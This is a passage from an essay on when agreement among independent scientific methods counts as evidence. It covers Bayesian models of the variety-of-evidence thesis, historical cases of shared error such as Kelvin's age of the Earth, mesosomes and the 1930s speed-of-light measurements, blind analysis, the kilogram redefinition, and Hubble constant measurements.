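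The exception also depends on the assumption that useless instruments give random results. Many faulty instruments are wrong in the same way every time, like a balance that always reads two grams heavy. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random instruments with biased ones that always give a positive result or always give a negative one. A second reading from the same instrument then adds no evidence. In the numerical example, the likelihood ratio for two readings from one instrument stays at 2.25, while the ratio for two separate instruments is still about 5.1.

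This rescued the thesis for instruments whose faults are either completely shared or completely separate. When Claveau allowed for partly shared faults, exceptions returned, but only if each source had at least an 82 per cent chance of being unreliable. He suggested that the thesis might hold for sources that people have reason to trust. Claveau and Grenier (2018), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that it can fail even for those sources, because scientists can vary what they test as well as the instrument they use.

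Suppose two unusual events each have a 20 per cent chance of happening if a hypothesis is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. A scientist checks for the first event with an instrument that has a 90 per cent chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 90 per cent chance of being stuck on positive. The result is positive, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 60 per cent. Repeating the test leaves that probability at 60 per cent. If she instead uses the same instrument to check for the second event and gets another positive result, the probability falls to 56 per cent. Two unusual events are less likely than one, so the second positive result makes it more probable that the instrument is stuck. Bovens and Hartmann found a similar effect with instruments that give random results when they are unreliable.

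The remedy is to change the instrument as well. If the scientist had used a separate instrument for the second event, the probability of the hypothesis would have risen to 69 per cent. Claveau and Grenier prove that, in their model, changing both the prediction and the instrument always gives more support than changing neither, and that using sources whose faults are completely separate is always better than using a single source twice. They still conclude that the general thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

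All these models simplify how a bad instrument behaves. Bovens and Hartmann, and Claveau, assume that its results carry no information. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, drop this assumption. Their reliable instruments make occasional random errors, and their biased ones lean towards one answer without always giving it. This is closer to how real instruments behave, since a bathroom scale that reads heavy still gives a higher figure for a heavier person. The difference between the models matters in practice because the value of a repeated result depends on how the instrument would fail, which scientists often don't know while they are still testing it.

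### Ruling out a rival

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach thinks that independence does not explain why a new method is valuable. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), he points out that the experiments on Brownian movement had almost everything in common. An experimenter who replaced pollen with powdered stone kept the same liquid, lighting and way of suspending the grains, so a draught that misled him in one experiment could easily have misled him in the other. The second experiment was still valuable because it tested some people's belief that the pollen moved because it was alive.

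Schupbach proposes that a new method adds support for a claim when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. To do this, the method should be very likely to give the same result if the claim is true, and very unlikely to if the rival is true. The methods only need to differ in the respect that tests the rival. Similarity in other respects can even help, because if only the material has changed, the other conditions can't explain a difference in the result.

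Suppose, using invented figures, that after the experiments with pollen someone gives a probability of 0.2 to the molecular explanation, 0.5 to a life force in the grains, and 0.3 to the catch-all. Powdered stone then moves in the same way. This is practically impossible if a life force causes the movement and practically certain if molecules do. If the catch-all predicts it equally well, the probability of the molecular explanation rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. A test with one more kind of pollen would have left it at 0.2, because all three hypotheses predict that the pollen will move.

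The gain depends on how plausible the eliminated rival was, given the earlier results. If the life force had started with a probability of only 0.05, ruling it out would have raised the probability of the molecular explanation from 0.2 to just 0.21. Schupbach also allows for rivals that could be true together with the claim. Molecules and a life force might both push the grains, for example, but they still compete because accepting one leaves less need for the other to explain the movement.

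Schupbach's account gives better practical advice than a general demand for variety. On his account, scientists should ask what else could have produced the agreement they already have, and choose a method that would give a different result if that were the cause. The laboratories with the contaminated bottle did this when they added a method with its own sample. Stegenga and Menon reply that conditional independence is still a sound condition where it holds, and they are right, since Schupbach's argument doesn't affect their proof. They agree with him that conditional independence does not explain why agreement seems so impressive.

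Schupbach includes the catch-all in his equations, but eliminating known rivals does not reduce the catch-all's probability. In the example, that probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 when the stone moved, because the catch-all gained part of the probability that the life force hypothesis lost.

### Does the same reasoning apply to models?

Schupbach says his account covers agreement between models as well as between experiments. Margherita Harris accepts the account for the experiments on Brownian movement but not for many models. In *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021), she imagines stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. The agreement is convincing because her weight would cause each scale to show that figure, and because the scales are unlikely to have the same faulty part. A model has no such causal connection to what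 it predicts. If a vaccine will stop an epidemic, that fact does not cause a set of equations to predict it.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, develops this into an argument against Schupbach. To explain why two models agree, she says, one has to suppose that their result is true and also that both models are good enough to find it, without relying on luck. Her main example comes from the philosopher Eric Winsberg and concerns how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Two climate models represent clouds in incompatible ways, and both give more than 2 °C. Harris considers three situations:

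- The scientist thinks that the difference in clouds matters to the result. Then at most one model can be right for good reasons, so the explanation that both are adequate is impossible.
- The scientist thinks that the difference doesn't matter. Then the models were bound to agree, and their agreement can't rule out any rival.
- The scientist doesn't know whether it matters. Harris argues that Schupbach's account fails here too, because it fails in each of the other two situations.

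The third step is doubtful. An unsure scientist can give some probability to both possibilities, and agreement can then help her decide between them. Suppose that, after seeing the first model's result, she gives a probability of 0.4 to the view that the result is true and both models are adequate, 0.3 to the view that the first model's treatment of clouds produced the result, and 0.3 to some other error that both models share. If the second model agrees, she can rule out the cloud explanation, and the probability of the first view rises to 0.57. Schupbach describes this kind of gain. The weakness in the third step matters because, according to Harris, this situation is probably very common.

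However, the shared error has also risen, from 0.3 to 0.43. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris's 2021 paper, distinguishes a gain in confidence from high confidence, which fits this result. It accepts her criticism of the independence condition that defenders of agreement between models had proposed, but argues that they never needed one to show a gain. If modellers replace a false assumption and still get the same result, they know that the assumption wasn't responsible for it. For high confidence, they would have to show that the result doesn't depend on any of their false assumptions. Real climate models also differ in many ways at once, as the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin has pointed out, so it is often unclear which assumption their agreement rules out as the source of a result.

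Harris thinks agreement between models may be informative for a different reason, which she illustrates with a room of five people, exactly one of whom witnessed a murder. The witness always tells the truth, and the others can only guess among ten equally likely suspects. If the first three people all name the same suspect, there is a 60 per cent chance that the witness is one of them, in which case the suspect is certainly guilty. Otherwise the suspect's chance of being guilty is still 10 per cent. The overall chance of guilt is therefore 64 per cent, and it rises to 100 per cent if all five agree. No explanation of the agreement is needed, and the four who guessed were right by luck.

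The calculation depends on knowing that there is a witness in the room. If there is only a 50 per cent chance of that, five matching answers leave the suspect's chance of guilt at 55 per cent. For models, the equivalent is knowing that at least one of them is adequate, but Harris warns that modellers may have overlooked whole classes of plausible models.

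## When have several methods agreed on a wrong answer?

By 1900, scientists had estimated the age of the Earth from its internal heat, the Sun's output, the salt in the sea and the thickness of the rocks. Many of the answers were near 100 million years, but the modern figure is 4.54 billion. Later, microscopists agreed that bacteria contained a structure that living bacteria don't have, and physicists agreed on a speed of light that was wrong by four times its stated error. Biologists built a dozen models, and nearly all gave the same doubtful result. These mistakes had different causes, and scientists could have found some of them much sooner.

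### The age of the Earth

Lord Kelvin assumed that the Earth began uniformly hot and has been losing heat through its surface ever since. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to putting a hot turkey in a freezer. At first only the skin is cold, so the temperature rises steeply just below it. As the cold spreads inwards the rise becomes gentler, and it halves each time the elapsed time quadruples. Someone who finds the turkey can therefore measure this temperature gradient and work out how long it has been there. For the Earth, the formula is

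t = T² / (πκG²)

Here T is the initial temperature, G is the temperature gradient near the surface, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used 3,900 °C for T, 36 °C per kilometre for G, and about 37 square metres a year for κ. With these values, the formula gives 100 million years. Because he was unsure of the gradient and the properties of the rock, he gave a range of 24 million to 400 million.

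Kelvin separately calculated how long the Sun could have been shining. The only plausible source of its energy known at the time was gravity, which releases energy as matter falls together. A uniform sphere with the Sun's mass and radius would have released about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for 19 million years at the Sun's present output. The Sun is denser towards its centre, which raises the total, and Kelvin set the limit at 100 million years. American Scientist infers that the agreement between this limit and his estimate of the Earth's age made him more confident in that estimate.

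In 1899, the Irish scientist John Joly divided the sodium in the oceans by the amount that rivers add each year and got about 90 million years. Geologists did a similar calculation with sediment. In 1860, John Phillips put the total thickness of the known strata at 72,000 feet. He assumed they had built up by an inch every 111 years, the rate at which the Ganges wears down its basin, and got 96 million years.

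These four figures make the agreement look closer than it was. Other geologists' estimates from sediment ran from a few million years to about 1.5 billion. Samuel Haughton published a figure near the top of that range in 1871 and one of 200 million years in 1878. According to the historian Joe Burchfield, many geologists also knew Kelvin's result and worked towards it. But *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* describes geologists as almost unanimous in opposing Kelvin, who later reduced his estimate to about 20 million years.

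John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found Kelvin's mistake about the Earth in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin in private, then published his objection in *Nature* in 1895. Kelvin had assumed that heat travels through the whole Earth as it does through solid rock. Perry pointed out that if the interior flows, even slowly, it can carry heat up to the crust and keep the temperature gradient near the surface steep for much longer. With a solid layer 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed fluid, the measured gradient fitted any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

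Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the Earth's response to the tides showed that it was as rigid as steel. Perry answered that a material can be rigid for a day and still flow over a billion years, and he compared rock with cobbler's wax. The comparison didn't change Kelvin's mind, although Kelvin himself used the wax in a demonstration. He put corks under a layer of it and bullets on top, and within a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk.

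Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because he left out the movement of the interior. The error is often blamed on his not knowing about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, but an article in American Scientist shows that adding this heat to his calculation would hardly change the result. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outer 100 kilometres or so, which contain about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. His estimate for the Sun was wrong because the Sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about at the time.

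Joly's method failed because the sea also loses sodium, for instance when salt deposits form. His figure is closer to how long sodium stays in the sea than to the sea's age. The sediment calculations left out strata that erosion had destroyed. The four methods had separate errors, but each measured time by something that runs down or builds up, and overlooked a process that replenishes it or takes it away. An omission like that can only make the age too low, so all four estimates were too low. They were so similar partly by luck and partly because of the influence of Kelvin's figure.

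Radioactivity did give scientists a better way to date rocks. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the ratio of the two in a rock shows its age. In 1907, Bertram Boltwood used this method to date rocks to between about 400 million and 2.2 billion years old.

### The bacterial mesosome

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron microscopes saw bags of folded membrane inside bacteria and called them mesosomes. To prepare cells for the microscope's vacuum, biologists usually fixed them with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide, removed the water, set them in resin and cut thin slices. Mesosomes kept appearing when they varied the details of this procedure.

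Some biologists also proposed a function for mesosomes. Pontefract, Bergeron and Thatcher (1969) described "clearly defined mesosomes" in cells fixed with osmium in *Mesosomes in Escherichia coli*. The mesosomes seemed to link the cell's membrane to the region that holds its DNA, so the three researchers proposed that a pair of mesosomes divides this region when the cell divides.

Other researchers froze bacteria quickly without a chemical fixative and found few mesosomes or none. When they fixed the cells before freezing them, mesosomes appeared again. Biologists eventually concluded that preparing the cells had produced the mesosomes. The different preparations had given the same result because most included a chemical treatment that disturbed the membrane.

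Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against trusting agreement. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it does. According to the summary of his argument in Culp's *Defending Robustness*, microscopists spent 15 years interpreting pictures of differently prepared cells as evidence for mesosomes before deciding that mesosomes were artefacts. Rasmussen concluded that robustness had failed as a test of what is real.

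Sylvia Culp replied in 1994 that robustness, properly applied, gives the right answer. According to Hudson's *Mesosomes* (1999), she tried to show that biologists had refuted the mesosome by comparing independent methods, or at least could have done so. Hudson rejected this account. He thinks the biologists used "reliable process reasoning", as he calls it, meaning that they worked out which procedure was reliable and then accepted what it showed. He similarly thinks Perrin relied on one trusted method.

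Rasmussen is right that agreement misled biologists in practice, since they drew the wrong conclusion from several preparations. They could have identified fixation as the shared step in advance, because everyone who fixed a cell knew that they were doing it. This matters because it would otherwise be too easy to excuse every such failure afterwards by saying that the methods were never truly independent. Freezing was a useful test because it let biologists change the shared step.

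Agreement alone couldn't settle whether mesosomes were real, because several preparations showed them and several others did not. Counting the preparations would only have shown which kind was more widely used. Hudson is right that biologists needed a reason to trust one side more. The experiments in which fixation brought the mesosomes back gave them that reason by showing why the two sets of results differed. Culp can fairly reply that comparing methods exposed the problem. Wimsatt's procedure also requires an explanation when results differ, which these experiments supplied.

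### Measured constants that drift and cluster

Physicists usually publish a constant with a stated error, an estimate of how far the measured value might be from the true one. The statistician W. J. Youden found that these errors were often much too small. He wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error either had stated. Repeating a reading on one apparatus shows how much the readings scatter, but it doesn't reveal an error that affects all of them.

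Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values with later, better ones. They found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors, much as people in psychological experiments are too confident in their estimates. They measured this with a "surprise index", the share of new results that differ from an old one by more than 2.3 times its stated standard deviation. If the old errors were correct and followed a bell curve, and the new results were much more precise, about one comparison in 50 should show a difference that large.

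For a while, measured values of the speed of light agreed too well. The table combines results reported in Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022) and Bokulich and Bocchi's *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*. The last column compares each with the modern value of 299,792.458 kilometres per second.

| Determination | Value and stated error (km/s) | Difference from modern value (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
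| Michelson, 1927 | 299,796 ± 4 | +4 |
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | −18 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | −21 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | −21 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | −16 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1941 | 299,776 ± 4 | −16 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | +1 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 0 |

Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, compiled recommended values of the physical constants. In 1929 he recommended Michelson's figure for the speed of light, which was nearly right. By 1941 he had eight newer or newly corrected results from six investigators, who had used four different methods. He combined them into a value four standard deviations too low. Birge did not believe some physicists' suggestion that the speed of light was changing.

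Birge later noticed that his eight results had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors implied. The four measurements from 1935 to 1941 in the table also agree too closely. This looked like success at the time, but it should have been a warning. If the errors were independent and as large as stated, four values would fall this close together only about once in 85 tries.

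Bokulich and Bocchi report an explanation that Birge took from his colleague Ernest Lawrence. A new apparatus usually has several faults and at first gives results far from the accepted value. The experimenter finds and corrects faults until the result is close to that value, and "then he stops!" Suppose the true value is 100 and the accepted value is 96. An apparatus has one fault that raises its reading by 6 and another that lowers it by 4, so it shows 102. The experimenter looks for something that raises the reading, and finds and corrects the first fault. The apparatus now shows 96, and he publishes. His correction was right, but the second fault is still there. If other laboratories do the same, they will all get about 96 even if their methods have nothing in common. Physicists call this a bandwagon effect.

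Birge had also made the 1935 result look more certain than it was. He separated its nearly 3,000 readings into a narrow group of "good" ones and a widely spread group of "bad" ones, and calculated the stated error of 6 from the good ones. Isaac notes that using all the readings would have given an error of about 13, putting the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations away.

People discovered the error because they needed accurate distances. During the Second World War, British engineers guided aircraft by timing radar signals, and got wrong distances unless they used a higher value for the speed of light. An error of 16 kilometres per second changes a distance of 300 kilometres by about 16 metres. After the war, Carl Aslakson compared distances measured by an American radar system with ground surveys and found a similar discrepancy. He checked the equipment and the calculations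 first, then worked backwards to find the speed that made the distances agree. Mary Jane Camplair, working for the Army Map Service, had separately found almost the same speed. Her analysis also showed that the discrepancy grew with distance, as it would if the speed were wrong. A fixed delay in the equipment would have added the same amount to every distance.

Isaac credits precision with ending the bandwagon effect, because the radar measurements were consistent enough to make the discrepancy impossible to ignore. That is part of the explanation, but the unusual precision of the 1935 measurement had helped to start the effect. The surveys mattered as much, because they gave Aslakson distances that didn't depend on the speed of light.

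Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge had a simpler fault. He used a value for the viscosity of air that was about 0.4 per cent too low. He calculated the charge from the speed at which tiny oil drops moved through air, which depends on the viscosity. By Stokes's law, the calculated radius of a drop is proportional to the square root of the viscosity, and the drag on it is proportional to the viscosity times the radius, so the calculated charge is proportional to the viscosity to the power of 1.5. His charge was therefore about 0.6 per cent too low and his value of Avogadro's number 0.6 per cent too high, and measuring more drops could not have corrected either value.

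According to Bokulich and Bocchi, nobody suspected this error for about 15 years, and it affected many other atomic constants that physicists calculated from the charge. Those constants could agree well with each other and all be slightly wrong. Physicists discovered the error when they used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in crystals, which gave them the charge by a method that did not involve air.

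### Models of group selection

In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists argued about whether natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. In group selection, traits spread because groups that have them last longer or found more new groups. Suppose some animals breed less than they could, and so avoid exhausting their food. Each leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that breeds as much as it can, but their group may survive when a group of faster breeders starves.

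The biologist Michael Wade examined twelve mathematical models of group selection in 1978. Almost all of them implied that it could matter only under conditions that should be rare in nature. But in Wade's laboratory experiments with flour beetles, group selection had a strong effect, and it could outweigh individual selection in the opposite direction under a wide range of conditions.

Wade then compared the models' assumptions, a comparison Wimsatt discusses in the 1981 paper that Soler and colleagues reprint. The models differed in many ways, but every model made at least three of the same five assumptions, and five models made all of them. Wimsatt says that all five assumptions are biologically unrealistic and that each makes group selection look weaker. One was that a single gene controls the trait, but several genes were involved in the beetles. Another was that groups differ in how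 long they last but not in how many new groups they start, which leaves out the more powerful kind of selection. Many models also assumed that group selection always opposes individual selection.

The assumption about mixing shows how such a simplification can determine the result. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another are restrained. If both send equal numbers of migrants into a common pool, and new groups form at random from the pool, each new group will be about 50 per cent restrained. A successful group then can't pass on the trait that made it successful, because its migrants are mixed with those from other groups. If migrants from each group stay together, the new groups will resemble the old ones, and selection can act on the differences between them.

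Both supporters and critics of group selection had built these models, so a shared prejudice against the idea does not explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a habit of treating a group as merely a collection of individuals. This habit made it natural to simplify the group's structure and hard to notice how much the simplification mattered. The models' agreement was pseudo-robust because different modellers had built the same flawed simplification into their equations.

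Wimsatt goes further and calls the models' conclusion about nature incorrect. Wade's beetle experiments don't fully support this. They showed that group selection can be powerful in populations set up by an experimenter, but they could not show how often such conditions occur in the wild, which biologists still dispute. Wimsatt's criticism of the models doesn't depend on the answer, because their agreement was poor evidence whether or not their conclusion was right.

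### Causes of false agreement

The cases suggest four main causes, and more than one may operate at once.

| Cause | Example | Could scientists have detected it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared assumption or step | Chemical fixation of bacteria, and the mixing of migrants in group-selection models | Yes, by listing what the methods shared and changing it |
| Adjustment toward an expected value | The speed of light in the 1930s | Partly, because the results agreed more closely than their stated errors implied |
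| Selective reporting | Birge's separation of good and bad readings | Yes, by anyone who had all the readings |
| A missing process that nobody had conceived | Nuclear fusion in the Sun | No, although conflicting evidence could show that something was wrong |

Selective reporting can make a result look more certain without changing its value. Millikan wrote in his 1913 paper that the 58 oil drops it listed were all the drops he had studied over 60 days. His notebooks show that he had left others out. The historian Allan Franklin recalculated the electron's charge and found that the omissions hardly changed it but made the stated error smaller. For the Earth's age, some of the selection happens in later accounts, since anyone who quotes only Phillips, Joly and Kelvin leaves out Haughton's estimate of 1.5 billion years.

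Perry's objection shows why the first and last causes need different remedies. Kelvin had stated his assumption that the Earth was rigid, so Perry could work out what would happen without it, using no new physics. Nobody could have made a similar correction for the Sun in 1895, because physicists did not yet know that atoms had nuclei. Rutherford recalled that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age "provided no new source of heat was discovered". A scientist who adds such a condition allows that the catch-all hypothesis might be true, but gives no indication of how likely that is or where to look.

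Geologists' need for more time was the best available sign that Kelvin's calculations lacked something. When Kelvin asked Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history had lasted a billion years, Ramsay said it certainly had, and he accepted ten billion too. He had no calculation to match Kelvin's, and ten billion years is more than twice the modern estimate of the Earth's age. But his view of the rocks conflicted with two physical estimates that agreed with each other, and explaining that conflict would have been more useful than adding a third estimate.

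### Blind analysis

Physicists can now use blind analysis to counter the habit of looking for errors only until they get the expected answer. Someone hides the result, for example by shifting the data by a secret number, until the researchers have finished correcting for errors. Suppose the accepted value is 100.0 and a new experiment currently gives 100.8. If someone has secretly subtracted 3.1, the researchers see 97.7. They can still find a faulty lens or a drifting clock, but they can't tell whether fixing it moves the result towards the accepted value. They have to decide on other grounds when the analysis is finished, and they learn the secret number only after that.

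Isaac describes an experiment at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, that measured how fast the magnetic axis of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, turns in a magnetic field. The physicists needed an accurate clock to get this rate, and an outsider secretly changed the clock's rate by a small amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional secret shift. They removed these six shifts only when every group had finished, and they learned the clock's true rate only after comparing the results and deciding to publish. The separate shifts kept the groups from adjusting to one another, and the altered clock kept all of them from adjusting to earlier measurements or to theory.

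Isaac says that blinding turns the researcher's bias into noise. Researchers may still stop looking for errors too soon, but the errors they miss no longer tend to bring the result closer to the accepted value. Different laboratories' results are then more likely to scatter, and the scatter indicates how large the errors are. If the physicists of the 1930s had worked blind, their values for the speed of light might have disagreed more, which would have given Birge a better idea of how uncertain they were.

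Blinding does not correct a fault that every analysis shares. A blinded microscopist would still have seen mesosomes in fixed cells, and a blinded Millikan would still have used the wrong viscosity. Blinding also protects only the side of a comparison that is blinded. In 2021, the average of the Fermilab result and an earlier one from Brookhaven, another American laboratory, differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations, and many physicists hoped it was a sign of unknown particles. In 2025, theorists based the prediction on a different method of calculation and the gap closed, while the measurement hardly changed.

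## How do scientists decide that measurements agree well enough?

Perrin saw his thirteen values of N before deciding that they agreed. In 2013, the international committee responsible for mass measurement, which planned to redefine the kilogram, specified in advance how closely new measurements of N and a related constant had to agree. The measurements then fell short of that standard, and the committee had to decide whether the shortfall mattered.

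Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. Physicists wanted to define it through the Planck constant h instead, and to define the mole as an exact number of particles, N. An exact value of h would let anyone with the right apparatus find an object's mass without comparing it with the cylinder. But that value had to match the old kilogram, or the figure for every mass would change, so laboratories had to measure h or N with masses traceable to the cylinder. Measuring either constant also gave the other, because physicists already knew the product Nh to better than one part in a billion from experiments on atoms and electrons.

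### Counting atoms and weighing with a current

One method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere of about a kilogram. In a silicon crystal, the atoms form a repeating pattern of tiny cubes, with eight atoms to each cube. Physicists measure the side a of a cube with X-rays and the sphere's diameter with laser light. If the sphere has volume V and mass m, and a mole of silicon has mass M, then

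N = 8VM / (a³m)

A one-kilogram sphere of silicon-28 has a volume of about 431 cubic centimetres. Its crystal is made of repeating cubes 0.5431 nanometres wide, each containing eight atoms, so the sphere contains about 2.15 × 10²⁵ atoms. The sphere also contains 35.74 moles, so one mole contains about 6.02 × 10²³ atoms. For an accurate result, physicists must also correct for impurities and the thin layer of oxide on the surface.

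The other method uses a Kibble balance, named after the British physicist Bryan Kibble. It has a coil of wire in a magnetic field. In the first step, the weight mg of a mass is balanced against the force on the coil when it carries a current I. This force is BLI, where B is the strength of the field and L the length of the wire. In the second step, the coil moves through the field at speed v, which produces a voltage U = BLv. Nobody can measure B and L accurately enough, but they cancel when one combines the two equations:

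mgv = UI

For one kilogram and a speed of one millimetre per second, both sides are about 9.8 milliwatts. The Planck constant, h, comes in through the electrical measurements. Physicists can produce voltages in exact multiples of a frequency times h/2e, where e is the electron's charge, and resistances in exact fractions of h/e². Electrical power is voltage squared divided by resistance, so it contains the factor (h/2e)² × e²/h. The charge cancels to leave h/4, so the balance can be used to measure h.

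A mistake about the spacing of silicon atoms doesn't affect a Kibble balance, and a mistake about local gravity doesn't affect the count of atoms. But both methods depended on the same cylinder for their masses, so the committee also set a condition about that.

### The committee's conditions

BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 16th CCM (2017)* (2017) repeats the four conditions from 2013:

1. At least three independent experiments, with both methods among them, give values of h with relative standard uncertainties no larger than 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 50 parts per billion.
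2. At least one of these has an uncertainty no larger than 20 parts per billion.
3. The laboratories have compared their mass standards with the cylinder as directly as possible.
4. Laboratories have tested the procedures for producing and distributing the new kilogram.

One part per billion of a kilogram is a microgram, so the first condition allows an uncertainty of 50 micrograms. According to Schwartz (2017), in *New Kilogramm*, the original condition required "consistent values" of h, but the 2017 text leaves out the important word "consistent".

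Metrologists usually test consistency with the chi-squared statistic. They subtract the average from each result, divide by that result's stated uncertainty, square the answers and add them up. For n results with correct uncertainties, the total should be around n − 1. Dividing the total by n − 1 and taking the square root gives the Birge ratio, named after Raymond Birge. A ratio well above 1 means that some of the stated uncertainties are probably too small. The eight values of the speed of light that Birge compiled had a ratio of about a half, so they agreed more closely than their stated uncertainties would predict.

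### The vote in 2017

The official plan was to redefine the kilogram as early as 2014, according to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012), from the committee that combines measurements of the constants. But the recommended value of the Planck constant, h, kept changing. PTB, the German metrology institute, complained that the value had changed since 1998 by the equivalent of 200 micrograms in a kilogram, according to the minutes in BIPM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017).

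The laboratories reduced the disagreement mostly by building better equipment. The American institute, NIST, replaced its third balance with a fourth. Like Perrin with Henri's film, NIST improved on a discordant result without explaining it, and could only guess that the old balance had an electronic fault. *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants* (Wood and Pachucki, 2017) gives the new balance's uncertainty as 13 parts per billion. The Canadian institute, NRC, reached 9.1 parts per billion by combining seven determinations made over three years with three different masses.

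By May 2017, eight results had uncertainties below 50 parts per billion, but together they failed the chi-squared test. If the stated uncertainties had been right, results would scatter at least this much only 2.2 per cent of the time. For the latest results from the three independent experiments, the figure was 0.15 per cent. NIST and NRC got different values although both used Kibble balances, and two silicon crystals also gave different values. If the theory behind one method had been wrong, that method's results should have agreed with each other and differed from those of the other method. Disagreement within each method instead pointed to faults in particular experiments.

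The Danish metrologist Lars Nielsen offered the committee three ways to deal with this. It could leave out the newest silicon result, multiply every uncertainty by 1.53, or use only the three independent experiments and multiply their uncertainties by 2.55. He thought the first two conditions were not strictly met without such an adjustment, but that all four were met "in spirit". PTB's representative said the conditions were not met and asked for a four-year delay. Nielsen also remarked that the laboratories that had agreed very well in a trial comparison of kilograms had in effect known what the results would be, which NRC's representative disputed.

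CODATA based its final calculation on a slightly different set of eight results, including a new French one. Wood and Pachucki report that the combined value of h had an uncertainty of 6 parts per billion, but that the data were "somewhat inconsistent", so CODATA widened the uncertainty to 10. In October, the committee that oversees the mass committee noted that the conditions "have been met", according to BIPM's *Proceedings of the 106th meeting* (2017).

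This decision was reasonable for its purpose, even though the conditions as originally worded had not been met. Makers of the most accurate class of commercial weights need a kilogram good to about 83 micrograms, and an uncertainty of 10 micrograms is far below that. Someone using the same eight results to test a theory to 10 parts per billion would have had good reason to wait.

### What fixing the constants settled

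On 20 May 2019, the Planck constant, h, became exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, and the Avogadro constant, N, became exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³ per mole. Both values are now fixed by definition and no longer measured. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) notes that the data on them no longer need to be considered.

Fixing the value of h turned the disagreement between laboratories into a disagreement about mass. Two laboratories that had found different values of h would now use the same h and find different masses for the same piece of metal. At the 2017 meeting, Antonio Possolo of NIST warned that the uncertainty would not "evaporate" when h was fixed. Laboratories therefore agreed not to issue their own kilograms yet. They use a consensus value, which a task group of the mass committee recalculates after each round of comparisons. BIPM's *Third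 Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025) gives the latest value as 12 micrograms below the old scale, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

The comparisons have since uncovered one of the faults. In the second round, BIPM (2023) reported that the results passed the chi-squared test but that the two most precise ones disagreed. A set of results can pass despite a conflict between two precise ones if several others are imprecise. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, put the gap between NRC and PTB in that round at 50 micrograms, with a combined uncertainty of 18 micrograms. PTB then examined the X-ray equipment it used to measure the oxide on its spheres and found that the software that fitted the spectra was unstable and underestimated the oxygen. Correcting this and a smaller effect added about 15 micrograms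 to the spheres' mass, and in the third round the gap was 28 micrograms.

Ten institutes took part in that round, and chi-squared was 5.5, below the limit of 16.9. But the organisers had excluded one of the Chinese institute's two weights, whose result was nearly five standard uncertainties from the average. The two weights differed by 195 micrograms although the same balance had measured both, so the excluded one had probably changed, but nobody found out why. The mass committee has again set conditions in advance for ending the consensus value, including that at least five experiments give consistent results in two successive rounds.

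### The Hubble constant

Measurements of the Hubble constant, the universe's present expansion rate, disagree much more. The constant is the speed at which a distant galaxy recedes divided by its distance. If it is 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs (about 326 million light years) away recedes at 7,000 kilometres per second.

Speeds are easy to measure from a galaxy's light, but distances are hard. In the traditional method, called the "distance ladder", astronomers find the distances of nearby objects by geometry, use them to calibrate the brightness of certain stars, and use those stars to calibrate exploding stars that are visible much further away. A second method starts from the early universe, when sound waves in hot gas left a pattern in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can observe. Cosmologists calculate the waves' true size, compare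 it with their apparent size in the sky, and use the standard model of cosmology to work out how fast the universe should be expanding now.

Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, used a third approach. The gravity of a galaxy can bend the light of a quasar behind it into several images. When the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times, because the light takes paths of different lengths. The delay and a model of the galaxy's mass give the distance. The main difficulty is that a uniform sheet of extra mass would change the calculated distance without changing how the images look, so the team also measured how fast stars move in the galaxy. They analysed eleven quasars blind and published the result unchanged.

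| Route | Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Local distance network, 2025 | 73.50 ± 0.81 | Distances of a few nearby objects |
| Lensed quasars, 2026 | 71.1 +2.4/−2.3 | Distribution of mass in and around the lensing galaxies |
| Galaxy clustering and the abundance of light elements, 2025 | 68.51 ± 0.58 | Size of the early sound waves and the standard model |
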